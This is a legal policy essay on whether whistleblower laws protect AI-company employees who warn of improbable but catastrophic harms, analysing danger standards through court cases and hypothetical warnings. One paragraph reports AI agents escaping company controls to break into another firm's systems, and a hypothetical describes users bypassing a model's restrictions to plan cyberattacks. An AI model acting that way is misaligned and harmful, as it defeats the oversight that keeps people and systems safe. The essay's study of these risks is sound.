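# Protecting warnings of low-probability catastrophic and unprecedented AI harms

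## Warning of an AI danger when no law has been broken

Whistleblower protection is the part of employment law that forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Punishment includes firing, demotion, suspension and threats. A worker who is punished can usually sue or complain to a government agency, and may get back the job or lost pay, or receive other compensation. The law protects only some warnings and reports, which are called *protected disclosures*. Whether a warning qualifies depends on who gave it, who received it and what it was about.

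In the United States, most whistleblower laws that cover private companies protect only reports of lawbreaking. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the standard case: an employee notices that the employer is committing a crime and tells the authorities. These laws suit that case, but they are a poor fit when an employee of an AI company believes that a new model could help someone kill thousands of people and no statute forbids releasing it. A few laws also protect warnings of this kind. They contain a *danger standard*, the part of a whistleblower law that specifies what kind of danger a warning must concern when nobody has broken a law. Its wording determines whether an employee who warns of a small chance of an enormous harm is protected.

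### Why most laws protect only reports of violations

The requirement that a law be broken rests partly on principle. Protecting whistleblowers interferes with an employer's freedom to choose whom to employ and on what terms, and the Institute for Law & AI says the usual justification is the public's interest in having its laws enforced. The requirement is also convenient for courts, which can compare what the company did with what the law requires. If the test were danger instead, somebody would have to decide how much danger is enough to justify protection.

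Congress has written whistleblower laws one industry at a time. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, lists laws covering nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. In finance, the laws followed disasters. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act.

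The tech industry has no whistleblower statute of its own, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. Its workers have to rely on laws made for other purposes. For example, staff of a listed company that sells AI products may be able to use Sarbanes-Oxley, but only if their disclosure involves securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of the securities regulator's rules, as Bloomberg Government notes in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The most important existing state law is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most companies that build the most capable models have their headquarters in California. It protects public and private employees who report to the government or inside the company, but the report must concern a violation of a law or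 regulation.

Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who discloses confidential test results about a danger that breaks no law could therefore be fired and sued.

The law does not forbid most of the dangerous things an AI company might do. As AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes, nobody can report a violation where there is no law to violate. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) finds no broad US requirement for companies to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that a company can release a model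 while ignoring its own safety policy and not necessarily break any law.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a hypothetical case in which a company trains a new model that outperforms its competitors' models. A routine internal test shows that users who get around the model's restrictions can make it plan and execute cyberattacks, which the testers expect would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. After a disaster, an inventive prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits. But an employee has to decide whether to report the danger before any disaster, when nobody can be sure the company has broken the law. An employee who reported the test results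 in confidence to a government agency might have no legal recourse after being fired.

A case close to this came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had got past the company's controls and onto the internet, where they broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (Merken and Scarcella). Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body beforehand, and conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

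### What a danger standard adds

Under a danger standard, the employee does not have to name a broken law. The best-known example covers federal employees, whom Congress has protected since 1978 for reporting certain dangers. The current wording, in the Whistleblower Protection Act, is "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Congressional Research Service, in *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), breaks a claim under that act into three elements: the person must be a covered employee, must have made a protected disclosure, and must have suffered a personnel action because of it. The danger standard bears only on the second element, so an employee who meets it can still lose on the other two.

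Danger standards also protect some workers outside government. One covers railroad workers who report a hazardous safety or security condition in good faith. California and Illinois have standards that can cover AI workers, and a bill now before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would create a federal one.

The main objection to protecting every warning about AI is that doing so could expose secrets. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's algorithms by hiring away one employee who knew them. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help somebody reproduce it. These are good reasons for some limit, but they bear more on who may receive a warning than on how probable the danger must be, because a confidential report to a government office exposes far less than a post on social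 media.

### The Right to Warn letter

The gap became a public issue on 4 June 2024, when 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

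The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the various risks are, but have only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. They reasoned that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But they said that confidentiality agreements keep employees quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower law does not help because it concerns illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

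The signatories addressed the letter to companies, not legislators. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, TIME reported. The signatories set no minimum probability or size of harm for a "risk-related concern", and their examples ranged from entrenched inequality to human extinction. A company can make a voluntary promise in such vague terms, but a legislator who wants courts to enforce it has to set a threshold.

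One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already risked losing his equity in OpenAI to keep his freedom to speak. He joined the company in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later. Its exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, which barred him from criticizing the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted by Simon Willison, reported that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. TIME's profile *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. In a discussion started by the user simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least about 85% of his family's net worth.

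He did not lose it in the end. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the provisions, and its chief executive said the company had never used the equity provision and that he had not known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*.

Writers on AI whistleblowing often cite the case, and it shows how much pressure a company can apply without firing anybody. It is a less clear example of a suppressed warning, because Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he wanted to stay able to criticize the company but was not yet sure what he would want to say. No danger standard covers a warning that nobody has formulated. A law can make such agreements unenforceable against protected disclosures, but that helps a former employee only if the eventual warning meets the danger standard and so counts as protected.

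### Four questions about a danger

The words "substantial and specific danger" combine several questions about the likelihood, timing and severity of the harm and the specificity of the warning. Under a *likelihood requirement*, the feared harm must be probable to some degree. Under an *imminence requirement*, the harm, or the risk of it, must be close in time. The risk can exist well before the harm; for example, a model that exists today may create a risk today of an attack several years off. Under a *specificity requirement*, the employee must identify a definite danger, not a general worry about the technology. A legislature can leave severity to judgment or write a *catastrophic-harm threshold* into the law, which is a fixed minimum of deaths, injuries or damage below which a risk does not count.

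A warning can do well on one of these four questions and badly on another. An employee might describe in detail how a particular model could cause a disaster and still think the disaster very improbable. It therefore matters whether a court weighs the answers together or requires a warning to pass each question separately. Under the second approach, a warning that fails on likelihood fails however many people would die. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, describe existing danger standards as focused on the seriousness and likelihood of the risk, which leaves room for either approach. All four questions are hard to answer for AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the nature and timing of the risks may be extremely hard to determine in advance and that experts assess them very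 differently, so an employee may struggle to prove a substantial and specific danger.

But the employee does not usually have to prove that the danger is real. Most danger standards require a *reasonable belief* or something close to it, meaning a belief that someone with the same knowledge could sensibly hold, even if it proves wrong. For federal employees, the test in Title 5 of the United States Code is whether a "disinterested observer" who knew what the employee knew or could readily find out could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Neither the employee's sincerity nor the agreement of colleagues is enough, according to the appeals court ruling that the Department of Justice describes in *White v. Lachance*.

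A reasonable-belief standard protects people who get their facts wrong for good reasons, but it does less for people who are right about a small probability. Suppose an employee believes, on good evidence, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The reasonableness of that belief doesn't settle whether the law covers a danger that unlikely. Hindsight is also little help in judging such estimates, because an employee who puts the chance of a disaster at 2% may have been exactly right even if no disaster happens.

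### Five test warnings

The standards are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. In each of the five hypothetical warnings below, an employee of an AI company warns of a danger, and the company has broken no law. The numbers in them are made up and are not estimates of any real risk.

1. **Planned model.** The company will start training a new model in three months. The employee sees a 5% chance that within three years someone uses it in an attack that kills 10,000 people.
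2. **Disputed evidence.** Some experts read a set of test results as a sign of misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Others disagree. The employee sees a 2% chance over five years of 1,000 deaths, while the employer puts the chance at 0.01%.
3. **Extinction.** The employee sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that a system kills all 8 billion people. This would be an *unprecedented harm*, one of a kind that has never happened, so that no past frequency exists from which to estimate it.
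4. **Tiny probability.** The feared harm is again the death of everyone, but the chance is 1 in 10^12, or one in a trillion.
5. **Ordinary.** The employee sees a 60% chance that a product flaw kills 20 people this year.

*Expected harm* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The last column of the table gives the simplest measure of it, expected deaths, where size is the number of people who would die.

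| Test warning | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned model | 5% | 10,000 | 500 |
| Disputed evidence | 2% (employee); 0.01% (employer) | 1,000 | 20 (employee); 0.1 (employer) |
| Extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion | 8 million |
| Tiny probability | 1 in 10^12 | 8 billion | 0.008 |
| Ordinary | 60% | 20 | 12 |

By the employees' estimates, the ordinary warning ranks first by probability and fourth by expected deaths. The extinction warning has the reverse ranking, with 16,000 times as many expected deaths as the next highest warning. But expected deaths are an average, and nobody would observe that number of deaths. If the employee in the extinction case is right, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody dies.

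## How likely the harm must be

Laws differ in how they set likelihood requirements. Some state the requirement explicitly, such as the UK law protecting warnings that somebody's health or safety is "likely to be endangered". The US phrase "substantial and specific danger" doesn't mention likelihood, but judges have interpreted it to require it. Other provisions require only that something could happen. None of these laws states a percentage, so an employee who thinks a disaster has a 2% chance of happening has to guess whether that is enough before deciding whether to speak.

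### The chief of the Park Police

The test that American judges apply to federal employees comes from a dispute about police staffing. In 2003 Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, which guards national monuments and patrols parks and parkways around Washington, D.C. The White House budget office had decided not to seek more money for her force. On 20 November she told a *Washington Post* reporter that she had too few officers to keep the public safe. On 2 December, the day the article appeared, she emailed a similar complaint to a staff member of the House subcommittee that handles the budget. That evening her supervisor barred her from giving more interviews without approval. Three days later he put her on leave, and the Department of the Interior fired her the following July.

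Chambers claimed protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The Board at first ruled against her because she had voiced a policy disagreement on which reasonable people might differ. She twice appealed the Board's decisions to the Federal Circuit. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), that court held that the Board had used the wrong test, one that applies to claims of gross mismanagement, which the statute lists separately. A debatable policy can still endanger people, and an employee who warns of the danger can be protected. Congress wrote a similar rule into the statute in 2012.

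The court then gave three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific enough:

- the likelihood that the danger will result in harm;
- when the harm may occur;
- the nature of the harm, meaning its potential consequences.

The judges wrote that a disclosure should get no protection if the danger could cause harm only "under speculative or improbable conditions". They also said that a harm likely in the near future counts for much more than one likely only in the distant future.

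In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied these factors to one of Chambers's statements, that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway often patrolled by two officers instead of the recommended four. The court found the statement protected. Accidents are a serious danger, and Chambers had named both the consequence and its cause. The likelihood factor was met because the harm "was certain, as it had already occurred". Her expertise in public safety also helped show that her belief was reasonable.

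The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011) dealt with the rest of what Chambers had told the reporter and the House staff member. The table lists the main rulings.

| What Chambers said | Protected? | The Board's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officers had left the smaller parks to guard monuments, and drug dealers were returning | Yes | The harm had already occurred |
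| With two officers on a parkway, police had to ignore drunk drivers | Yes | The danger had already occurred |
| Officers worked 12-hour shifts with few bathroom breaks | No | She gave no example of a resulting danger |
| She feared that a visitor or employee would come to harm or die | No | Too vague, with nothing specific to support it |
| The staffing crisis would "almost surely" cost lives or destroy a monument | No | Too speculative |

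Chambers won because the Board protected her statements about car accidents, drug dealers and drunk drivers. It found that the department would have taken no action against her without those statements, and it ordered the department to cancel her leave and her removal. The Board did not protect her warning about the gravest danger she had raised, the loss of life or of a national monument.

Chambers had called the disaster almost certain. The Board objected that she had given no information for judging that prediction. It accepted that there might be a staffing level below which somebody could reasonably predict harm, but she had said nothing to indicate that her force had reached it. The Board found her claim of high probability insufficient because it was unsupported, not because the attack was too improbable. It did not have to decide whether a well-supported claim of low probability would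 have been enough.

The Employment Law Group, a law firm, noted that about a week before the 2008 ruling, the department's inspector general had found the Park Service understaffed and security at the monuments inadequate. That finding supports her concern that the monuments were vulnerable to an attack, but it does not show that an attack was likely.

### Whether severity can make up for low probability

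The 2008 opinion supports two answers. The Federal Circuit said that likelihood and timing affect how *specific* a danger is, while the potential consequences affect how *substantial* it is. The statute requires a danger to be both. If a court applies this division strictly, a larger death toll makes a danger more substantial but not more specific, so it would not make a warning about an improbable harm protected.

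Summarizing earlier cases in 2010, the Federal Circuit similarly said that employees had succeeded when they could point to harm that had already happened or describe in detail why harm was likely to follow soon.

The other answer is that a court weighs the three factors together, so a terrible consequence can offset a modest probability. The 2008 opinion says that the factors "guide" the decision, which is how judges usually describe a list of considerations to balance. It sets no minimum probability and does not require the same probability for a sprained ankle as for a nuclear accident.

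Some of the court's examples also fit this second answer better. The 2008 opinion quotes a 1978 Senate committee report saying that the law would protect an engineer at a nuclear regulator who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate. An inadequate cooling system may run for years without killing anyone. The committee did not suggest that the engineer would have to show a meltdown was probable.

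Two cases that the court cited in 2010 are similar:

- In *Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board*, an agency that transported nuclear weapons planned to hand safety management to people without the right education and experience, and an employee objected. The court held that her detailed account of the risks was enough for the Board to hear her case. That was a preliminary victory, since she still had to prove her claim.
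- In *Braga v. Department of the Army*, a designer of body armor warned that real mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. The Board protected his complaint. The harm depended on a soldier wearing the armor and then meeting a mine.

The court's wording supports the strict answer, but its examples fit the balancing answer better. Neither *Chambers* ruling concerned an employee with good evidence of a small chance of enormous harm, so the question remains open. An employee could argue from the reactor example that severity should count. But it would be unwise to rely on that argument when reporting a 1 in 1,000 risk, because a court could call such an event "improbable" in the ordinary sense of the word.

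### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *Chambers* test covers federal employees. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would use the same phrase for current and former workers at private companies, including independent contractors. Apart from reports of lawbreaking, the bill would protect two kinds of report, with very different requirements for how likely the harm must be.

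One kind concerns an "AI security vulnerability", which is any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" somebody to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. This wording requires only a possibility, so the employee does not have to think a theft likely. The employee also does not have to show that a thief would do any harm. The main limit is that the technology must be at or beyond the state of the art.

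The other kind concerns a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. Each part of this wording affects warnings about low-probability harms.

**"Failure to appropriately respond."** In addition to identifying a danger, the employee must believe that the company has responded badly to it. An employee who tells a supervisor about a danger nobody else has noticed may have no failure to report yet. The less likely the harm, the more easily the company can say that doing nothing was appropriate.

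Courts often presume that when Congress reuses a legal phrase, the phrase keeps the meaning that earlier rulings gave it. If they read "substantial and specific danger" this way, the *Chambers* factors would apply, including the remark about improbable conditions.

The words "may pose" soften the standard, but it is unclear by how much. They could mean that the employee need only show that the AI system might create the danger. On that reading, uncertainty about whether a model has a dangerous capability would not defeat the claim. But the danger must still be substantial and specific, and if a court understands that phrase to include likelihood, "may" does not remove the requirement.

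**"Reasonably believes."** This test forgives mistakes of fact, but it does not lower the level of danger that the employee must believe in.

Suppose one employee discovers that an outsider might be able to copy a model, and another discovers that the same model might help someone kill thousands of people. The bill protects the first employee's warning if copying is merely possible, but it protects the second's only if the danger is substantial and specific. There is a sensible reason for the difference, since somebody can check a security lapse now, while the danger from a model is partly a forecast. But much of the concern about theft is that a thief might use the model to hurt people, and the bill sets no likelihood requirement for that harm.

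Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, expect that "for better or worse" it will probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. Sayidali and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up, and that the phrase suits the uncertain risks of advanced AI better than California's law, which sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They are right about severity, because a flaw that would kill 20 people can qualify under the federal phrase. Their case is weaker on uncertainty, because the likelihood factor in *Chambers* counts against warnings of improbable harms, which many warnings about advanced AI concern.

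The sponsors' announcement, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), describes the bill as protecting people who disclose failures to respond to "substantial dangers", omitting the word "specific". In *Chambers*, "specific" was the word that covered how likely a harm was and how soon it might occur. If the bill itself omitted that word, courts would have less reason to require that a harm be probable.

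S. 1792 has seven sponsors from both parties, but the Senate has taken no action on it since 15 May 2025, when it was introduced and referred to a committee, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Two of the sponsors, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, submitted amendment SA 6115 to the annual defense bill on 24 June 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means that senators may bring it up later but have not voted on it. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to the bill's and call it the proposal's best chance of a vote. Neither S. 1792 nor the amendment was law in early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, and Congress still had to pass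 it.

### New York's law

New York already applies the phrase to private employers. Section 740 of its Labor Law forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses to a supervisor or a public body an employer's activity, policy or practice that the employee reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to Sayidali and colleagues, state laws mostly protect only reports of violations, and New York is the exception.

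Until January 2022, the section required an employee who warned of a public danger to show that the employer had actually broken a law and that the violation created the danger. Under the amended text, a reasonable belief in either a violation or a public danger is enough. The section now also covers former employees and many independent contractors.

"Poses" requires more than the federal bill's "may pose", so an employee who says that a model might turn out to be dangerous has a weaker argument under New York's wording than under that of S. 1792. New York's courts do not have to follow *Chambers*, which interprets a federal statute. They could find it persuasive, or they could decide that a severe enough risk is a substantial danger even when the harm is unlikely. For an employee of an AI company in New York, section 740 is still a large improvement on a law that covers only violations,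 because the employee does not have to find a broken rule.

### "Likely" in the United Kingdom and "very likely" in the European Union

British law puts likelihood into the statute. Under section 43B of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a disclosure can qualify for protection if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The list includes danger to health or safety, even where no law has been broken, and covers cases where any individual's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered".

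The best-known ruling on "likely" is *Kraus v Penna*, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided in 2003. Kraus, a consultant who advised on a company's plans to cut jobs, warned that the company could breach employment law and might face claims for unfair dismissal. The tribunal held that this was not enough, because "likely" requires more than a possibility or a risk. The information must tend to show that a breach is "probable or more probable than not", meaning a probability above 50%.

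*Kraus* concerned a likely breach of a legal duty, so the tribunal did not have to decide what "likely" means for endangerment. But section 43B uses the same word for both, and a tribunal could well give it the same meaning. The Court of Appeal later rejected *Kraus* on whether the legal duty must actually exist, but did not change the reading of "likely".

The bar could arguably be lower. In *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), the House of Lords held that "likely" in disability discrimination law meant "could well happen". If tribunals applied that meaning to whistleblowers, a worker who saw a 30% chance of danger might qualify. It would probably not help a worker who saw a 1 in 1,000 chance, because few people would say that something so improbable "could well happen".

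The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has the strongest wording on likelihood. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and it defines information on breaches to include reasonable suspicions about breaches that have occurred or are "very likely to occur". The directive has no general danger standard, so it does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaches no covered law, however likely the harm. Member states can go further in their own laws.

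The probability in the directive, however, is that of the breach, and the harm that might follow can be much less likely. This could help employees of AI companies. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it extends the directive to reports of infringements of the act. If a company is certain to skip a required assessment, an employee who reports this is reporting a certain breach, even if the danger that the assessment would have examined has a probability of 1 in 1,000. When a legislature requires companies to handle a risk, a law that protects only reports of violations can cover a low-probability danger better than a danger standard does.

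### A likely harm or a likely exposure to risk

The British wording contains an ambiguity that affects most danger standards. To *endanger* people is to expose them to a risk of harm. A person can be in danger and come out unhurt. "Likely to be endangered" therefore seems to ask how likely it is that people will be exposed to a risk, which is a different question from how likely they are to be hurt. The two probabilities are related as follows:

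*probability of harm = probability of exposure × probability of harm if exposed*

Suppose a company is certain to release a model next week, exposing people to a 2% chance of disaster. A warning about the release would satisfy a rule that requires *exposure to the risk* to be more likely than not, because exposure is certain, but it would fail a rule that requires the *harm* to be more likely than not.

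If the model is already in use, a worker in Britain may not have to show that danger is "likely". Section 43B also covers warnings that someone's health or safety "is being" endangered, and the *Kraus* test does not apply to those words.

The Board in *Chambers* used both readings without remarking on it. It said that the danger from drunk drivers had "already occurred", meaning that the police had left suspected drunk drivers on the road. Exposure to that danger was enough, so Chambers did not have to name anyone the drivers had hurt. The security gap at the monuments also existed already, but the Board treated that warning as a prediction of disaster and found it too speculative.

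Some of the difference comes from details that Chambers gave about the drivers but not about the monuments. Repetition probably explains more of it. Suppose each drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious crash. After a thousand such drivers, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A small risk repeated often enough makes harm likely, and the two readings then give the same answer. The readings give different answers when the danger arises only once. If a model might cause extinction, nobody can observe a thousand releases of it to measure the average outcome.

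The exposure reading needs a lower limit on the size of a risk. Everyone is always exposed to some risk of one in a trillion, so without a limit every warning passes, including the test warning with that probability. How likely the harm must be therefore depends on the words "danger" and "substantial" instead of the word "likely". That may be an improvement, since people already consider severity when they decide what to call dangerous. They would call a flight with a 2% chance of crashing dangerous, but not a picnic with a 2% chance of rain.

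A harder problem is that the answer can depend on how the employee describes the uncertainty. A 2% risk from a model might mean that the model works as its designers think and that using it carries a 2% chance of disaster. It might also mean that the model has a 2% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would make disaster almost certain, and is otherwise harmless. The overall probability is about 2% in both cases, but in the second an employer could argue that exposure itself is only 2% likely, because a model without the flaw exposes nobody to danger.

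Warnings about AI often resemble the second case, because researchers do not know what a model would do in circumstances they have not tested. The best reply to the employer is that risk depends on what people know at the time. A company that releases a model without knowing whether it has the flaw exposes the public to a 2% risk, just as a person who pulls the trigger of a gun that may be loaded endangers whoever is in front of it. A legislature could settle the matter by defining exposure by the information available when the employee gives the warning.

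### The case for a likelihood requirement

The argument for protecting only warnings of probable harm has three premises:

1. Most fears of improbable harms come to nothing, and protecting them all would bury the serious warnings under noise.
2. Each protected warning costs the employer something, and only a probable harm justifies the cost.
3. Judges should not decide policy disputes, and without a likelihood requirement almost any policy dispute could become a claim about danger.

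Officials have limited time, and an agency that received a thousand vague worries a month might miss the one report that mattered. But the probability of a harm is a poor guide to whether a report is vague. In *Chambers*, the rejected prediction came with a claim of near certainty and no supporting facts, so a requirement of evidence would have filtered it out just as well. A likelihood requirement also excludes an employee who estimates a 1% risk from careful tests, even though officials can check those tests.

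Such a requirement also rewards exaggeration. If the law protects employees who warn that a disaster is likely but not those who warn of a 2% chance, employees have a reason to call every disaster likely. Officials would then receive less accurate information from the people who know the systems best.

Courts that judge warnings one at a time can also miss the combined risk. Suppose there are 100 separate dangers, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A likelihood requirement could deny protection to all 100 warnings because each danger is improbable, yet the chance that at least one catastrophe happens is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

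When warnings are protected, an employer can lose secrets, staff time and the freedom to dismiss someone whose judgment it no longer trusts. Bullock and Arnold think the burden of the AI bill is small. The bill only bars companies from punishing people who make lawful disclosures, and doesn't stop them from releasing a product or require any particular safety practice. On this view, protecting a warning should require a much lower probability of harm than ordering a company to withdraw a model, because a warning only gives somebody the chance to investigate.

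If any nonzero probability of catastrophe were enough for protection, the danger standard would exclude almost nobody. Almost anyone at an AI company could say that the company's work carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and nobody could prove them wrong. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work might send such a warning to gain protection.

Other parts of whistleblower law deal with some of this. The employee's belief must be reasonable, which rules out a made-up probability. The warning must also have contributed to the punishment. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, even an agency that acted partly because of a protected disclosure can win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. That burden is high, though, so an employer might keep a bad employee to avoid a lawsuit. This risk is a good reason to require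 some minimum probability, but not one as high as 50%, and it does not explain why the minimum should be the same for 20 deaths as for 8 billion.

**Policy disputes.** In 2008 the Federal Circuit recognized that almost any decision about police spending could be described as a risk to public safety, because police make the public safer and their budget limits how much they can do. The same is true of AI companies. Decisions to release a model, delay a test or move staff from safety research to product work could raise or lower the chance of an accident, and employees will disagree about all of them.

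The court nevertheless refused to accept that a warning should be excluded because it concerned a policy decision, and told the Board to look at the danger that the policy might have created. Whether harm is likely is a narrower question for judges than whether the policy was wise, but not necessarily an easier one. To decide whether an AI disaster is probable, a judge may have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The reasonable-belief test spares the judge part of this work because it requires only that an informed observer could reach the employee's estimate. Someone must still decide what probability is high enough, and a legislature is better placed than a judge to decide that in advance for all cases.

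Together, the premises support requiring that the employee have evidence and that the probability of harm be more than negligible, but not that the harm be more likely than not.

### The ordinary and extinction warnings

The ordinary warning concerns a 60% chance that a product flaw kills 20 people this year. The extinction warning concerns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a system kills everyone. The table applies each law's likelihood wording to both, assuming that the employee's belief is reasonable and the warning meets the law's other conditions. For the EU, it also assumes that the company has broken no law, as already stipulated, and will not break one.

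| Standard | Ordinary warning | Extinction warning |
|---|---|---|
| *Chambers* test (US federal employees) | Passes | Probably fails, unless a court lets severity offset probability |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Passes if the company has failed to respond | Probably fails; "may pose" gives the employee an argument |
| New York section 740 | Passes | Uncertain; fails if state courts follow the strict reading of *Chambers* |
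| UK section 43B | Passes, since 60% is more likely than not | Fails if the harm must be likely; may pass if exposure is enough |
| EU directive | Fails, because there is no breach | Fails, because there is no breach |

The ordinary warning meets the standard wherever the law covers dangers at all. The extinction warning concerns about 670,000 times as many expected deaths, but none of these standards securely protects it.

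An employee with the extinction warning could improve the odds of protection by also reporting the facts behind the estimate of 1 in 1,000, since those facts might qualify even if the estimate did not. The Merit Systems Protection Board protected Chambers's general statements about declining safety when they summarized specific facts that she had also disclosed. The employee could likewise report that a model had failed a particular test, that the company had left out a particular safeguard, and that the estimate was based on these facts.

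Mixing protected and unprotected statements also helped Chambers when the department based one charge on several of her remarks to the newspaper. Because one remark was protected, the Federal Circuit threw out the whole charge. But that rule comes from the formal procedure for disciplining federal employees. A private AI company that can fire people without stating a charge could say that it objected only to the extinction estimate, and the employee would have to show that the protected facts played a part in the firing.

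## How soon the harm must be expected

A probability of harm means little without a time period. If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any given month, the chance is about 1.2% over a year and 11% over ten years, so an employee who looks far enough ahead can make a small risk look considerable. This is one reason some laws require imminence, though they differ on what must be imminent.

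Suppose engineers discover weak rock under the site of a new dam. The builder will pour the foundation next week, the reservoir will fill in two years, and the dam could burst at any time in the fifty years after that. Whether the danger is imminent depends on which event has to be close:

- *The harm.* The dam bursts and people drown. This may be decades away.
- *The exposure to risk.* People start living below a full reservoir. This is two years away, and it will happen even if the dam never bursts.
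- *The last moment for prevention.* After this point nobody can stop the harm. If workers can treat the rock only before concrete covers it, this moment is next week.

The last moment to prevent the harm is hard to pinpoint. Next week is the last chance to do it cheaply, but the owner could still pour the foundation and then leave the reservoir empty. The same is true of AI, since a company can train a model and then decide not to release it.

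The timing factor in *Chambers* concerns when the harm would occur. Laws on workplace safety and pollution have dealt with slow harms for decades, and their wording is more varied.

### Dangerous work in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets federal courts stop work that puts employees in "imminent danger". OSHA, the agency that enforces the act, gives the definition in *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*. A danger qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately", or if the harm could come before the act's ordinary enforcement procedures had time to remove the danger. The second test is closer to the last-moment meaning than the first, which depends only on how soon the harm is expected, because the second lets a court act when ordinary enforcement would be too late.

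The slower remedy can take years, because an employer who contests a safety citation in good faith does not have to fix the problem until the proceedings end. In one case they lasted nearly five years. Read literally, the second alternative could therefore cover a harm that is years away, but the agency reads it more narrowly. According to OSHA's *Imminent Danger*, death or serious harm must be possible within a short time, for example before the agency could investigate. The same guidance relaxes this for toxic substances and other health hazards, whose harm "does not have to happen immediately" if exposure will shorten people's lives. So when the injury is a slow disease, the agency looks at exposure, even though the statute contains the word "immediately".

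Section 11(c) of the act forbids employers to punish an employee for filing "any complaint" under it, and does not require the harm to be imminent. Imminence matters when a worker goes further and refuses to work.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall, Secretary of Labor* (1980) concerned a refusal of this kind. At an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, maintenance workers sometimes had to step onto a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. On 28 June 1974 one of them fell through it and died. Two others, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, warned their managers about the danger, and on 9 July Deemer contacted OSHA. The next night their foreman ordered them onto the screen, and they refused. The company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

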